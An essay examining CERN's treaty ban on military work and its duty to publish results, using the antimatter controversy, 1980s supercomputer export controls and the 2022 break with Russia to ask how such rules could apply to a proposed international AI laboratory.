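# CERN's ban on military work and its duty to publish, applied to an international AI laboratory

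## What CERN's two rules say, and what dual-use means

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is an intergovernmental laboratory for particle physics on the edge of Geneva. Its member states share the cost of accelerators too expensive for any of them to build alone. According to CERN's timeline, delegates of nine European states signed its founding treaty, the CERN Convention, in Paris on 1 July 1953, and three more states said they would sign soon. The treaty took effect on 29 September 1954.

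CERN's Convention bars the laboratory from military work (the military exclusion) and requires it to make its results available to everyone (the publication rule). Researchers and politicians have since proposed a "CERN for AI", a public institution that would pool states' money, computing power and researchers to do advanced AI research. Both rules are harder to apply to AI than to particle physics, because armed forces want AI and some of its results could help someone cause serious harm. Whether an AI institution could keep either rule, in what form, and what it would lose without them all depend first on what the rules require.

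### The text of Article II

Both rules are in one sentence of Article II, paragraph 1 of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The preceding sentence defines CERN's scope as collaboration among European states on nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and on closely related research.

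"Pure scientific and fundamental" research means, roughly, research that aims to understand nature rather than to make something. The phrase is vague, but paragraph 2 limits it to a closed list of activities. Under the text as amended in 1971, CERN may build and run laboratories for research on high-energy particles, including cosmic rays. It may also organise related co-operation in theoretical nuclear physics, the exchange and training of scientists, and advice to other institutes. The Council, where each member state has one vote, can add programmes by a two-thirds majority, but only if they fall within that list.

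The founders deliberately left a nuclear reactor off the list. Lew Kowarski, a physicist who helped plan the laboratory, explains in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) that atomic energy made governments willing to spend, but also security-minded and inclined to work alone. High-energy physics avoided this problem because it was close to uranium fission but separate from it. Strasser (2009), in *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe*, adds the technical reason that a reactor produces plutonium, which would have tied the laboratory much more closely to weapons. The founders therefore chose a subject in which the ban on military work would be fairly easy to keep, so it is hard to say how much of CERN's civilian character comes from the rule and how much from the physics.

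The military exclusion depends on the purpose of the work. CERN would breach it by running an experiment to meet an army's need, but not by running one that a weapons designer later finds useful. In the French text, which Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* (1953) prints beside the English, CERN "s'abstient de toute activité à fins militaires". John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, translates this as "refrains from any activity for military purposes" in his section of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, by Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), and suggests that the French is perhaps clearer than the English. The signatories declared both texts "equally authoritative" in the closing clause of the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear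 Research* (1960).

The English and French wordings differ slightly. "Requirements" suggests a need that some defence ministry has specified, so a narrow reading might allow a weapons project that nobody had ordered. "Fins", meaning ends or purposes, rules out such a project. But "no concern with" is broader than "activité", because it can cover association with other people's weapons work as well as CERN's own.

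CERN's practice, as Ellis describes it, fits the wider reading. He recalls one prospective partner whose researchers turned out to work on military lasers and another whose institute worked on ballistic missiles. Talks ended in both cases. Where an institute does both civilian and military research, CERN collaborates only with the civilian groups, and a fence across the campus separates them from their military colleagues. This account rests on one physicist's memory, omits names, and comes from a paper that argues for civilian-only research. Ellis also concedes that CERN can hardly check whether all of its roughly 12,000 outside researchers respect the peaceful mission.

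The important word in the publication rule is "generally". Member states get no privileged access, and there is no list of approved readers. Hansard (1953) records that a British minister told Parliament in July 1953 that the results would be "publicly available", so at least one signatory took the audience to be the public at large. The rule has no exception for security, commerce or danger. It also sets no deadline, format or price, though CERN has since filled some of those gaps with open-access and open-data policies.

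The duty to publish falls on CERN alone. Under Article III, member states must help scientific information to circulate, but any of them may withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security. A government could therefore belong to CERN and run a secret weapons programme at home. Strasser notes that several European states, including Switzerland, had atomic bomb programmes in these years, and that the Swiss government objected only to military research done jointly with other countries.

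Both rules have strong legal protection. Amending Article II requires written acceptance from every member state, so a single government can block a change. If member states disagree about what the Convention means and the Council cannot resolve the dispute, they must take it to the International Court of Justice unless they agree on another way to settle it. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government. Its Director-General may not accept gifts with conditions that conflict with the organisation's purposes, which rules out donations for secret or military research. An AI institution that copied the two rules into a policy document, without a treaty behind it, would have none of these protections.

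The rules do not restrict the later use of a published result. In a notice in Kowarski's 1961 report, CERN claims no property in any invention described there and "offers it for the free use of research institutions, manufacturers and others", which would include arms manufacturers. By contrast, Altmann and colleagues quote a declaration by the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna in Russia, also an international organisation, that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes". It is hard to see how anyone would enforce that once a result is in a journal. Ellis writes that non-member countries promise in their co-operation agreements with CERN to use the results of the co-operation for non-military purposes only. That promise binds only the countries that sign it, not everyone who reads the published results.

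### How the rules support each other, and where they conflict

The duty to publish makes the ban on military work more credible. Outsiders find it difficult to check a laboratory's purposes, because it can describe them in many ways, but they can much more easily check whether it publishes papers. Armed forces also usually want to keep the research they pay for from their rivals, so a laboratory that must publish its results is a poor place for that research.

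Swiss officials reasoned this way before the treaty existed. Strasser found in the Swiss archives that, in November 1951, the government told its delegation that Switzerland would take part only if the organisation was open to all European nations, including those of Eastern Europe, kept nothing secret, and pursued only scientific and civilian goals. Albert Picot, a Geneva politician in the delegation, wanted the negotiations to stay under UNESCO, the United Nations body for science and culture, partly because UNESCO was "a glass house" that nobody could suspect of hiding military secrets. He later told the Swiss parliament that states build atomic bombs in extremely secret places and that CERN would not be such a place.

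The military exclusion protects publication in turn. Some of the physicists the Swiss government consulted feared they would lose the freedom to share their research if it had military relevance. François de Rose, the French diplomat who chaired the founding conference of 1951, remembered the same worry in *Origins* (2014). He recalled that governments had used scientists' work for military ends, secrecy had followed, and communication between research centres had stopped. CERN's statutes took the opposite approach, and because CERN has no military client, it has no military secrets to keep.

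The glass-house argument is incomplete, because openness keeps out work that has to be secret but not open work that armies find useful. Governments in the early 1950s knew this. Alan Waterman, director of the US National Science Foundation, told an American commission in 1952 that radar, the atomic bomb and jet aircraft all rested on foreign research that the United States had been able to access readily. The historian John Krige, who quotes him in Physics Today (2004), argues that a European laboratory suited Washington partly for this reason. The hydrogen bomb was drawing American physicists back into weapons work, so it helped if Europeans did good basic physics in the open. American visitors to the laboratory could also discreetly learn how able their Soviet colleagues were.

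Publication gives every military access to the same results, which limits the advantage any one of them gains, but some are better able to use those results than others. Waterman thought that the United States had gained perhaps more than any other power from discoveries made elsewhere, by perfecting them at home. Strasser reports that in informal conversations during the founding talks, French and Italian delegates wanted to keep Eastern countries out because they feared the laboratory would give those countries valuable information and get nothing comparable back.

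The planners welcomed some spill-over. Kowarski writes that they wanted a field close enough to fission for its successes to have a "beneficial influence on the national pursuits". The drafters accepted that armies would be among the readers of CERN's results, and asked only that CERN not work for them. If they had cared only about denying help to armies, they would have restricted who could read the results.

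### Two senses of dual-use

Writers usually call this kind of knowledge "dual-use". They use the term in two senses, which *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) compares.

In the civil-military sense, a technology is dual-use if it can serve both civilian and military ends. American export regulations use the term this way, and count terrorist uses along with military ones. Nuclear fission is the standard example. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, also led to nuclear power stations.

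The misuse sense of "dual-use" comes from the life sciences and does not require military involvement. Its usual definition dates from a 2004 US National Research Council report, known as the Fink Report. It covers research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly divert to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that a looser definition covering any technology with good and bad uses would include kitchen knives. They suggest a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm as one possible threshold.

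Their example is H5N1 bird flu. In work published in 2012, scientists altered the virus so that it could pass between mammals through the air. They said this was necessary to protect public health. Critics replied that the scientists had created a new pandemic risk in the pursuit of knowledge. A research moratorium and limits on publication followed. The publication limits lasted only a few months, until the scientists revised their paper, while a freeze on American federal funding lasted until 2017.

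Suppose a laboratory under CERN's two rules had done this work. The military exclusion would not have stopped it, because the purpose was medical. The publication rule would have *required* the laboratory to release the results, and Article II makes no exception for a hazardous result, meaning a finding, method or model whose release could help someone cause serious harm. A laboratory can therefore follow both rules and still do dual-use research in either sense.

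### Models, weights and the meanings of "CERN for AI"

An AI laboratory would run into this gap early because of the form its results take. An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers design its structure but do not write its behaviour line by line. During training, computers run the model on large amounts of data and adjust its weights, often many billions of internal numbers, until the outputs improve.

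Although a leading model is very expensive to train, copying its weights costs little. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can turn a customer away, watch for misuse or shut the service down. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer gives up those controls over every downloaded copy and has no practical way to recall it.

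The word "results" in Article II is harder to apply to AI. A physics paper reports a measurement, and a reader who wanted to make a weapon from it would still have nearly all the work to do, whereas an AI result can itself be a working tool. If an AI laboratory adopted the publication rule word for word, a lawyer could argue that it had to publish only a paper about its model, the paper and the training code, or both of those and the weights. Even the paper alone may reveal a lot. Grinbaum and Adomaitis mention a Stanford group that published a method for producing a capable language model, Alpaca, cheaply and easily.

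The military exclusion is hard to apply to general-purpose AI models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe large language models, the models behind today's chatbots, as a "generalist technology" whose outputs range across many kinds of use. CERN's founders could leave the reactor off their list, but no one can separate out the military uses of a general-purpose model in that way, because the same skill at writing code that helps a hospital also helps a military cyber unit.

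How much this matters depends on what "CERN for AI" means. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first proposed the idea publicly at a United Nations summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which finds its goals and form still ambiguous. The term could mean a European public laboratory that would give the continent's researchers the computing power and staff they lack separately. It could mean a safety research centre that would study how AI systems fail and how to make them reliable, perhaps without building leading models. Or it could mean a single international developer that would build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, on behalf of many states. The safety centre could probably publish much of its work, though a paper on how to break a model's safeguards may itself be hazardous. The broadest reading of the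 publication rule would require the single developer to give the weights of the world's most capable model to anyone who wanted them.

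## Antimatter at CERN: research with no military purpose but a possible military use

CERN enforces the military exclusion mainly by choosing whom it works with. The campus fences and the broken-off talks over lasers and missiles that John Ellis recalls are visible examples, but CERN does most of the screening through paperwork. In the paper by Altmann and colleagues, Ellis says that the memoranda of understanding for individual projects contain non-military clauses like those in the co-operation agreements. His examples include a study of a large atom interferometer and the feasibility study for the Future Circular Collider, CERN's proposed next big machine. Outside researchers count as CERN personnel while they work there, so CERN expects them to follow its code of conduct, including its peaceful mission.

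National funders do some of the checking. In Britain, the research council that pays for CERN physics must ensure that the scientists it funds respect the Convention. Ellis adds that CERN's insistence on open-access publication is a further obstacle for partners who do military or dual-use research.

These checks work on institutes and projects, but individuals are harder to monitor. For example, Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel Prize-winning American theoretical physicist, came to CERN as a guest professor in September 1971. That summer the New York Times had begun publishing the Pentagon Papers, leaked US government documents on the Vietnam War. They revealed that JASON, a secret group of scientists, had advised the US Department of Defense on bombing. *The Protest that Never Was*, by Hof, Ienna and Turchetti, reports that Gell-Mann had helped draft JASON's plan for a barrier against infiltration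 along the Ho Chi Minh trail, and that the bombing that went with it killed civilians.

Gell-Mann worked on quarks at CERN. Hof and colleagues, who used CERN's own archives, describe his advisory role as unrelated to the laboratory, and the managers seem to have seen it the same way. But the managers worried about a protest, so they postponed the lectures he was due to give in June 1972, and he did not speak until January 1973. Meanwhile, between a quarter and a third of the personnel supported a petition against the war. The managers and the member states' delegates made sure that the petition did not appear in public under CERN's name.

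This and the refusals Ellis describes suggest that CERN has been stricter with institutes than with individuals. An institute's missile work could end talks about a collaboration, but CERN treated a visitor's advice to the Pentagon as his own business as long as he gave it elsewhere. That policy is workable for a laboratory with thousands of visitors, but it means the military exclusion has never guaranteed that the people doing CERN's physics have no military employer.

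### The dispute over antiprotons

In the 1980s critics raised a similar objection to a whole line of research. Every particle has an antiparticle with the same mass and the opposite charge. When the two meet they annihilate, and their mass turns into energy. This releases more energy for a given weight than any other nuclear reaction. CERN made antiprotons, the antiparticles of protons, by firing protons at a target. It collected them in a storage ring and slowed some down in a second ring, the only one of its kind. On the night of 17 July 1986, a visiting American team held antiprotons in an electromagnetic trap for about ten minutes, which nobody had done before. The researchers hoped eventually to test basic theory by comparing the masses of the proton and the antiproton to better than one part in a billion.

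Gsponer and Hurni argued in *Antimatter weapons (1946-1986)* that CERN's antimatter research also served weapons research. The two physicists belonged to an independent institute in Geneva, and André Gsponer had once worked at CERN. They first published the argument in a French magazine in 1986.

Their best evidence was a study that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did for the US Air Force. RAND started it in 1983 and published a version in 1985. The study covered rocket propulsion and power supplies as well as weapons, and its plan included a role for CERN. Its author thought an American production plant was desirable but not needed in the near term, as long as someone could bottle antiprotons in Europe and bring them to the United States.

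The critics also pointed out that physicists from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that developed the atomic bomb, were preparing their own trapping experiment at CERN, officially as pure research. Los Alamos scientists had promised papers on producing and storing antimatter to a conference in Madrid that summer. Ten days before it opened, they withdrew without a convincing explanation. Gsponer and Hurni inferred that American authorities had stopped them because the subject was militarily sensitive. That is possible, but they cite no document or witness. They also state that the US Air Force sponsored the leader of the team that trapped the first antiprotons in July.

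To show how CERN's leaders saw the matter, the critics reprinted remarks from a colloquium held in Paris on 14 October 1985 for the fortieth anniversary of the French Atomic Energy Commission, which has a military division. Carlo Rubbia, a Nobel laureate in line to become Director-General of CERN, called its antiproton source "a real production factory" and speculated about what one could do with a few grams of antiprotons. He had calculated that a milligram might power a round trip to Mars. He thought better techniques could collect antiprotons a thousand times more efficiently, and that the possible applications were "worth being studied".

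Robert Klapisch, CERN's director of research, called these ideas futuristic but would not rule them out within two or three decades. He expected that in three or four years CERN could fill a bottle with 10⁸ or 10⁹ antiprotons that a truck could carry to another laboratory. Antimatter reminded him of the early laser, which one of its discoverers had reportedly called a solution looking for a problem.

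Neither man mentions weapons in these excerpts, which the critics selected and translated, and Rubbia's example is spaceflight. But the remarks weaken one possible defence of CERN, that its managers thought of antiprotons only as a tool for physics, because both men were openly looking for other uses. Neither says in the quoted passages which uses CERN would refuse.

### How much antimatter CERN could make

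Whether this research mattered for weapons depended on how much antimatter it could produce. Gsponer and Hurni put the amount of military interest at about one microgram, a millionth of a gram, and CERN's output at 10⁷ antiprotons a second. One antiproton weighs 1.67 × 10⁻²⁴ grams, so a microgram contains about 6 × 10¹⁷ antiprotons. At that rate, CERN would need 6 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or roughly 1,900 years, to make a microgram, even if no antiprotons were lost. They thought a military programme would need at least 10¹³ a second, a million times CERN's rate, which would produce a microgram in about 17 hours.

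In the English text, Rubbia says that CERN makes "one nanogram per day". That would be about 7 × 10⁹ antiprotons a second, 700 times the critics' rate, and a microgram (1,000 nanograms) would take less than three years. The unit had already been wrong in the printed French text, which said *microgram* and which a translator's note corrects to *nanogram*.

Rubbia's "nanogram" is probably a slip for "picogram", which is a thousandth as much. At the same event, Klapisch said that the capacity to produce and store antimatter had grown by eleven orders of magnitude since 1955, when physicists at Berkeley discovered the antiproton and found perhaps a dozen. That growth implies about 10¹² antiprotons, which weigh 2 picograms. He also said that Rubbia's few grams lay another twelve orders of magnitude away, which again puts CERN at a few picograms. The critics' rate works out at 1.4 picograms a day.

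Klapisch was speaking loosely and only guessed how long the Berkeley experiment had lasted, so his figures do not establish the daily rate. But a later report in the Mail & Guardian is also evidence against a nanogram a day. It put the total mass of antiparticles made in Europe and the United States over 20 years at less than a microgram. At a nanogram a day, CERN alone would have exceeded that within three years.

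Rubbia's thousandfold improvement would have cut the 1,900 years to about two, so closing the gap was not entirely fanciful. But making antimatter would still have taken far more energy than it released. By the critics' own account, fewer than one collision in thirty yields an antiproton, even when the protons have an energy of about 120 GeV (a unit of energy used in particle physics). An accelerator therefore has to put at least 3,600 GeV into its beam for each antiproton, and the antiproton gives back less than 2 GeV when it annihilates. Gsponer and Hurni accepted that antimatter could never fuel a power station, but they thought an army might pay for a small, powerful weapon even if making it wasted energy.

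### What other physicists thought

Marek Thee, a researcher at the International Peace Research Institute in Oslo, found the critics' article disturbing, so in April 1987 he sent it with three questions to 29 prominent physicists for second opinions. Twenty-two replied, most of them connected with the Pugwash Conferences, a forum where scientists discuss arms control. *Antimatter Technology for Military Purposes* (Thee, 1988) contains excerpts from their letters.

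Most of them were sceptical. Frank von Hippel of Princeton called military use "unfeasible in the foreseeable future". Bernard Feld of MIT thought it was at least three or four decades away. Klaus Gottstein, of the Max Planck Society in Germany, agreed that CERN's output fell short by a factor of a million, and found it hard to imagine anyone turning the laboratory equipment into a transportable weapon. Peter Weinzierl of Vienna could not see why anyone would pay for antimatter, since weapons-grade fissile material was practically free in comparison.

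The wording of Thee's questions probably made sceptical replies more likely. He asked whether antimatter could help to build new weapon systems within five to seven years. According to the critics, RAND had given that period for finding out whether antimatter could be mass-produced and stored in a transportable form at all. Thee later conceded that he might have overemphasised the near term. Some of the replies were also overconfident. Kosta Tsipis of MIT dismissed bottling antiprotons as fanciful even for science fiction, nine months after the team at CERN had done it on a small scale.

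One respondent recalled how badly experts had misjudged nuclear physics, and Thee took up the point in his conclusion. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The first atomic bomb exploded twelve years later. The comparison with antimatter is limited, because uranium already contains the energy that a chain reaction releases, whereas making antiprotons takes far more energy than they can give back. Still, Rutherford's mistake is a reason not to base a rule on expert opinion that a military use is far off.

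Thee's dossier contains no statement from CERN's management. The fullest defence of the laboratory came from Jorma Miettinen, a radiochemist in Helsinki. He thought the critics' science was sound but warned against smearing CERN. He wrote that CERN was fully international and all its research was open, so he was sure that nobody could misuse it for military research. In the same letter he predicted that antimatter would find practical uses in some decades, most likely military ones.

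This repeats the glass-house argument, which does not answer the critics' complaint that visitors could learn the physics openly in Geneva and do the secret work at home. Gsponer and Hurni had themselves used CERN's results to estimate how many antiprotons a weapon would need, and a weapons laboratory could do the same.

Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, relied instead on political barriers. He could imagine someone moving a few antiprotons from CERN to the United States for a military project "technically, but not politically". Philip Smith, of the Dutch Pugwash committee, wanted a firmer safeguard. He suggested that the countries paying for CERN should press it to stop exporting antimatter to any laboratory that would not promise to keep it out of weapons work. If antimatter weapons were a ridiculous idea, he reasoned, the ban would do no harm. He admitted that nobody could do anything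 about a laboratory that broke its promise in secret.

Smith's ban would not have changed CERN's duty to publish. Bottled antiprotons are a material rather than a research result, so CERN could have published every measurement and still refused to supply the antiprotons. An AI laboratory could not separate results from materials so easily, because a model's weights are both the result and the working tool.

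### Purpose and usefulness

The two sides were partly answering different questions, because Article II forbids work with a military purpose but not work that turns out to be useful to an army. The critics showed that the US Air Force took antimatter's possible military use seriously enough to pay for a study. Their evidence of a military purpose at CERN is much weaker, mainly an employer, a sponsor and some withdrawn conference papers.

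An experiment's purpose is hard to determine even with good evidence. The team that trapped the antiprotons wanted to compare two masses, and CERN had a scientific interest in the answer. If the Air Force paid the team's leader, it may have had its own reasons, perhaps only to keep up with the field. The experiment was civilian if only the researchers' aim counts, but less clearly so if the sponsor's aim counts too.

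The Los Alamos group is a bigger difficulty for CERN. Ellis believes CERN has always applied its rule strictly. The group may have qualified as the civilian side of a mixed laboratory, which his fence rule allows. If it didn't, it is unclear why CERN should exclude one institute for missile research when it did not exclude another for nuclear weapons.

The rule was easier to keep because the military use was so remote. Output was a million times too low for military use, so governments had little reason to demand CERN's antiprotons or classify its measurements. CERN did not treat the antiproton source as a strategic asset either. Feder (1997), in *With New Funding, Antimatter Research to Continue at CERN*, reports that the laboratory shut the antiproton complex at the end of 1996 to free money for the Large Hadron Collider. Antimatter research continued only because outside funding let CERN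 convert part of the complex into a new machine.

Talk of bombs returned from time to time, but as a matter of publicity. When CERN announced the first antihydrogen atoms in 1996, the head of the experiment discussed bombs in an interview with a French newspaper, which, in the view of Europhysics News (1996), helped stir up the headlines. In 2009, before the release of a film in which terrorists steal antimatter from CERN, the laboratory told the public not to worry, according to Physics Today's *CERN allays antimatter movie fear* (2009). The quantities were still tiny. *Probing the antiworld* (Charlton and Hangst, 2005) describes researchers at CERN routinely making millions of antihydrogen atoms, but ten million of them weigh less than a ten-billionth of a microgram.

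Remoteness does not explain everything CERN did, since it also gave up possible partners over military lasers and ballistic missiles, which were not remote. But turning away a partner is a fairly easy way to keep a rule. The rule would have been much harder to keep if CERN's own output had become valuable to armies. If CERN had reached 10¹³ antiprotons a second, the purpose of its experiments would have been the same, so Article II would still have allowed them and required CERN to publish the results. Governments would then have had a strong reason to step in. CERN never faced that pressure over antimatter, so the case does not show whether a rule about purpose could survive it.

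### CERN's rule for its own use of AI

CERN now applies the same test to AI. Its enlarged directorate has approved an AI strategy for the whole organisation that includes a set of general principles, Mnich reports in an article for CERN. The ninth and last principle reads: "Any use of AI at CERN must be for non-military purposes only." "Use" here includes developing and deploying AI as well as running it. The principles bind CERN, its personnel and anyone who uses its computing facilities, including visiting researchers. They include no method for finding out what a visiting researcher is really working on.

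Like Article II, the ninth principle covers purpose but not later uses. CERN's AI strategy for 2026 to 2030 favours releasing software and datasets openly, while protecting "critical assets and data". If CERN released a program for spotting unusual events in a detector and an arms company adapted it to pick out targets, nobody at CERN would have broken the principle.

The principles also restrict suppliers less than CERN restricts research partners. Under the strategy, CERN plans to adopt mature products from outside where they suit the laboratory. The ninth principle limits what CERN may do with such a product, but none of the nine addresses whether the company also sells to armed forces. CERN could therefore buy an AI system from a defence contractor, although it broke off talks with an institute over missiles.

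So far CERN has had little difficulty following the principle, because it wants AI mainly for its own physics and administration. The planned uses include finding rare signals in collision data, simulating experiments and predicting equipment failures. Even these are closer to military use than antiprotons ever were, since air forces also want to predict engine failures.

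## The 1988 Cray computer and the break with Russia: when governments' security policies reached CERN

CERN can turn away a partner who does military work, but governments decide who may buy the most powerful computers made in their countries, and CERN's member states decide which countries it works with. In the late 1980s the United States attached security conditions to a supercomputer at CERN. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the member states ended most of CERN's co-operation with Russia and Belarus. In both cases governments limited who could take part in research that had no military purpose.

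### A locked computer centre

John Hearns was a graduate student at CERN in 1986. In *A little Data News*, a post to a mailing list about computer clusters, Hearns (2018) recalls that CERN had never locked or guarded its computer centre before it acquired a Cray X-MP, one of the fastest machines of its day, from the United States. He says the American export conditions required a locked centre with access cards. Everyone who received an account, including Hearns, had to sign a promise not to give Russian colleagues access or run programs for them.

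Hearns was writing from memory more than thirty years later, and he has some details wrong. He dates the purchase to 1986 and calls the machine an X-MP/24. In *Fifty years of research at CERN, from past to future*, David Williams, who led the laboratory's computing division until the end of 1996, lists a larger model, the X-MP/48, which CERN had from 1988 to 1993. CERN's *Computing History* also gives 1988 as the year the Cray arrived. CERN seems to have rented the machine rather than bought it, since its *Proposal to make an amendment to the contract* (1988), a paper for its Finance Committee, concerns a lease.

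These mistakes do not undermine his main claim. According to Computer Weekly's *Heroes of the web*, Ben Segal of CERN's computing staff bought two routers in 1987 to separate the Cray's new, secure part of the network from the public part. That fits a delivery in 1988 and means CERN planned special protection for this computer before it arrived. Hearns is still the only source for the promise about Russian colleagues, but the promise closely matches what American policy required at the time.

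### The American "no access" policy

In March 1984 American officials decided to seek an agreement with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. They wanted to keep the machines away from citizens of the countries on the banned list of COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc and China. Japan agreed, and from then on both countries would export supercomputers only if the buyer denied those citizens access.

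The US State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), declassified papers from August of that year, gives the details. The papers do not name CERN, but they state that the condition applied to all supercomputer exports. They also note that few people knew about the arrangement and that officials should treat its existence as classified. A student in Geneva could therefore have signed the form with no way to learn where it came from. Controls of some kind were still in place when CERN's machine arrived. CBR's *Cray to Deliver a Cray X-MP EA-416 Supercomputer to the Finnish State* (1988) reports that Finland's order for a similar machine was also subject to them.

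The officials worried mainly that supercomputers, although general-purpose, could help to design nuclear weapons, hunt submarines and develop the missile defences that President Reagan wanted. A visiting scientist might run a military calculation that was impossible on the smaller machines at home, or learn enough to help build a supercomputer there. Scientists from the banned countries had already used American machines for hundreds of hours. Some officials thought this was enough time for significant military work, but they did not cite a case of it.

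The policy was stricter abroad than in the United States, which had no general ban. Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses* mentions an Eastern European scientist who was using a Cray in Colorado in 1985 to study comets. By then Japan had refused about three dozen visa applications to honor the agreement, and the State Department papers warn that the partnership would be hard to maintain without similar controls in the United States. The officials considered three policies for U.S. universities and companies: no access, no access except with government approval, and supervised access.

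A complete ban would be simple, and the government could enforce it through visas. Few people would lose access, and the United States would be following the rule it imposed on its customers. But a ban would also stop harmless research, might provoke new restrictions on American scientists working in the banned countries, and would offend universities. Supervised access would let basic science continue, and the managers of each computer centre would screen visitors' programs and so learn more about what they were running. The managers would also have to act as security officers, which the officials assumed they would dislike. Allowing supervised access at home would also make it hard for the United States to keep demanding a complete ban abroad.

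The US government was divided. At the meeting on 12 August 1985, the Department of Energy and the White House science office would not yet support even a ban on government-owned machines. They had not been briefed on the threat and felt the facts were not well developed.

Universities were more openly opposed. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research in the United States, was spending $200 million on supercomputer centres at four universities. It put a clause in the contracts barring citizens of China and of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. The universities refused to sign. The NSF then softened the clause into a promise to follow whatever policy the government eventually adopted. Two centres accepted this, but Illinois and Cornell still objected, and the NSF dropped the clause for them. Arthur Kusinski, an NSF lawyer, thought people exaggerated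 the danger, because few such visitors came and they got very little of the scarce supercomputer time. Donald Goldstein of the Pentagon answered such doubts by pointing out that the Soviet bloc had no supercomputers and was trying to get them.

CERN was in a weaker position than Illinois or Cornell because it needed an American export licence. Buying from Japan would not have helped, since Japan had agreed to impose the same condition. According to Physics Today, two of CERN's largest member states, West Germany and Britain, already had agreements with Washington on supercomputer access.

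CERN was a civilian laboratory, but it still had to keep Russian physicists away from its American supercomputer, because the controls depended mainly on which countries' citizens might use the machine. By contrast, Risk Report's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes how American officials later approved a Cray for the defence ministry of Israel, a friendly country, which planned to use it for intelligence work on codes and code-breaking. The sale went ahead even though experts from five agencies had voted against it in October 1995 because nobody could verify how Israel would use a computer at a secret site.

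Those physicists probably lost little. Hearns remembers that CERN's simulation programs ran poorly on the Cray, which was eventually used mainly to store and serve files. According to CERN's own history, the software was hard to adapt because CERN's programmers had tested it thoroughly only on IBM machines of a different design. The conditions Hearns describes restricted only access to the computer, so CERN could still publish everything physicists calculated on it. CERN kept both its ban on military work and its publication rule, but it could no longer offer all its scientists the same tools.

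### Ending co-operation with Russia and Belarus

The exclusion after 2022 went much further, and CERN's own member states imposed it. On 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and stopped new collaborations with Russian institutes. In June 2022 it announced that it intended to let the co-operation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire in 2024, and it confirmed this at the end of 2023. The agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024 and the one with Russia in November.

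The member states gave a political reason for the break. They condemned the invasion and Belarus's part in it, and argued that one country's attack on another contradicted the values of an organisation built on peaceful collaboration across borders. They also expressed support for Russian colleagues who rejected the war. Their case did not depend on whether Russian physicists had done military work at CERN, so the ban on military work was not the legal basis for the break.

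The Council's decision excluded people by employer rather than by citizenship. A Russian physicist with a job at a French university could stay, but a colleague at a Moscow institute could not, whatever either of them thought of the war. By contrast, the promise that Hearns signed concerned "Russian colleagues" as such. A rule about employers is easier to defend as fair to individuals, but it still punishes people for the acts of a government they may oppose.

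CERN kept one large link with Russia. The Council did not cancel CERN's separate agreement with the international institute at Dubna, in Russia, and in May 2025 Altmann and colleagues reported that the co-operation was continuing under restrictive conditions. The most obvious difference between Dubna and the Russian national institutes, which lost their links with CERN, is that Dubna belongs to several states.

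Altmann and colleagues wrote for the Science4Peace Forum, a group of scientists who oppose the break. They stress that CERN had not excluded a country's scientists in this way even during the Cold War. The only earlier case they give is from 1993, when CERN excluded Serbia and Montenegro to carry out a binding United Nations Security Council decision during the wars in Yugoslavia. The promise about the Cray is a slight exception to their claim, because it shut Soviet physicists out of one facility, but not out of the laboratory.

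Their comparison with 1993 suggests a possible rule that an international laboratory should exclude a country only when the Security Council requires it. This would protect scientists from the quarrels of the governments that pay for the laboratory. But Russia, the United States, China, Britain and France each have a veto in the Security Council, so the laboratory could never exclude any of them without that country's consent, however serious its conduct.

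The critics also argue that the break does practical harm. CERN lost resources and expertise, and many of the scientists who had to leave say they would not come back even if the Council lifted the ban. Some may now be motivated to do military research instead. This last point is plausible, since physicists who can no longer work at CERN still need jobs, but the critics give no figures or examples.

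More broadly, they claim that the sanctions belong to a general strategy that was already in place and had little to do with Ukraine. As evidence they quote a report by two German science bodies, the Leopoldina academy and the national research funder DFG, which describes growing political pressure to limit co-operation with certain countries for strategic advantage. That report dates from 2024, so it cannot show what governments wanted before the invasion. It does support the narrower worry that pressure to exclude scientists would not end with Russia, because it also discusses no longer admitting young Chinese academics on Chinese state scholarships.

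Finally, the critics fear that scientists who accept sanctions give up their independence to political leaders. Politicians already had power over CERN through its Council, which consists of the member states' delegates. During the founding talks, the Swiss had insisted that the laboratory also be open to Eastern Europe, but Article II does not promise this. The Convention protects the purpose of CERN's work and the release of its results far more firmly than any outside country's right to take part.

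### Collider papers without author lists

The war also disrupted publication through a dispute over author lists. A paper from a large experiment at the Large Hadron Collider lists everyone in the collaboration who has earned authorship, often thousands of people, along with their institutes. After the invasion, some members did not want to appear beside Russian institutes, especially those whose leaders had publicly supported the war. Others faced restrictions at home. Altmann and colleagues report that DESY, a German particle-physics laboratory whose staff work on the collider, banned its scientists from publishing jointly with sanctioned institutions. But leaving the Russians out would have denied them credit for work they had done.

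While they argued, the collaborations kept posting finished papers online without lists of authors, but held them back from journals. They reached a compromise in early 2023. Russian and Belarusian scientists kept their names on the papers, but a general note replaced the names of their institutes, describing each only as an institute covered by a co-operation agreement with CERN. Journal publication then resumed.

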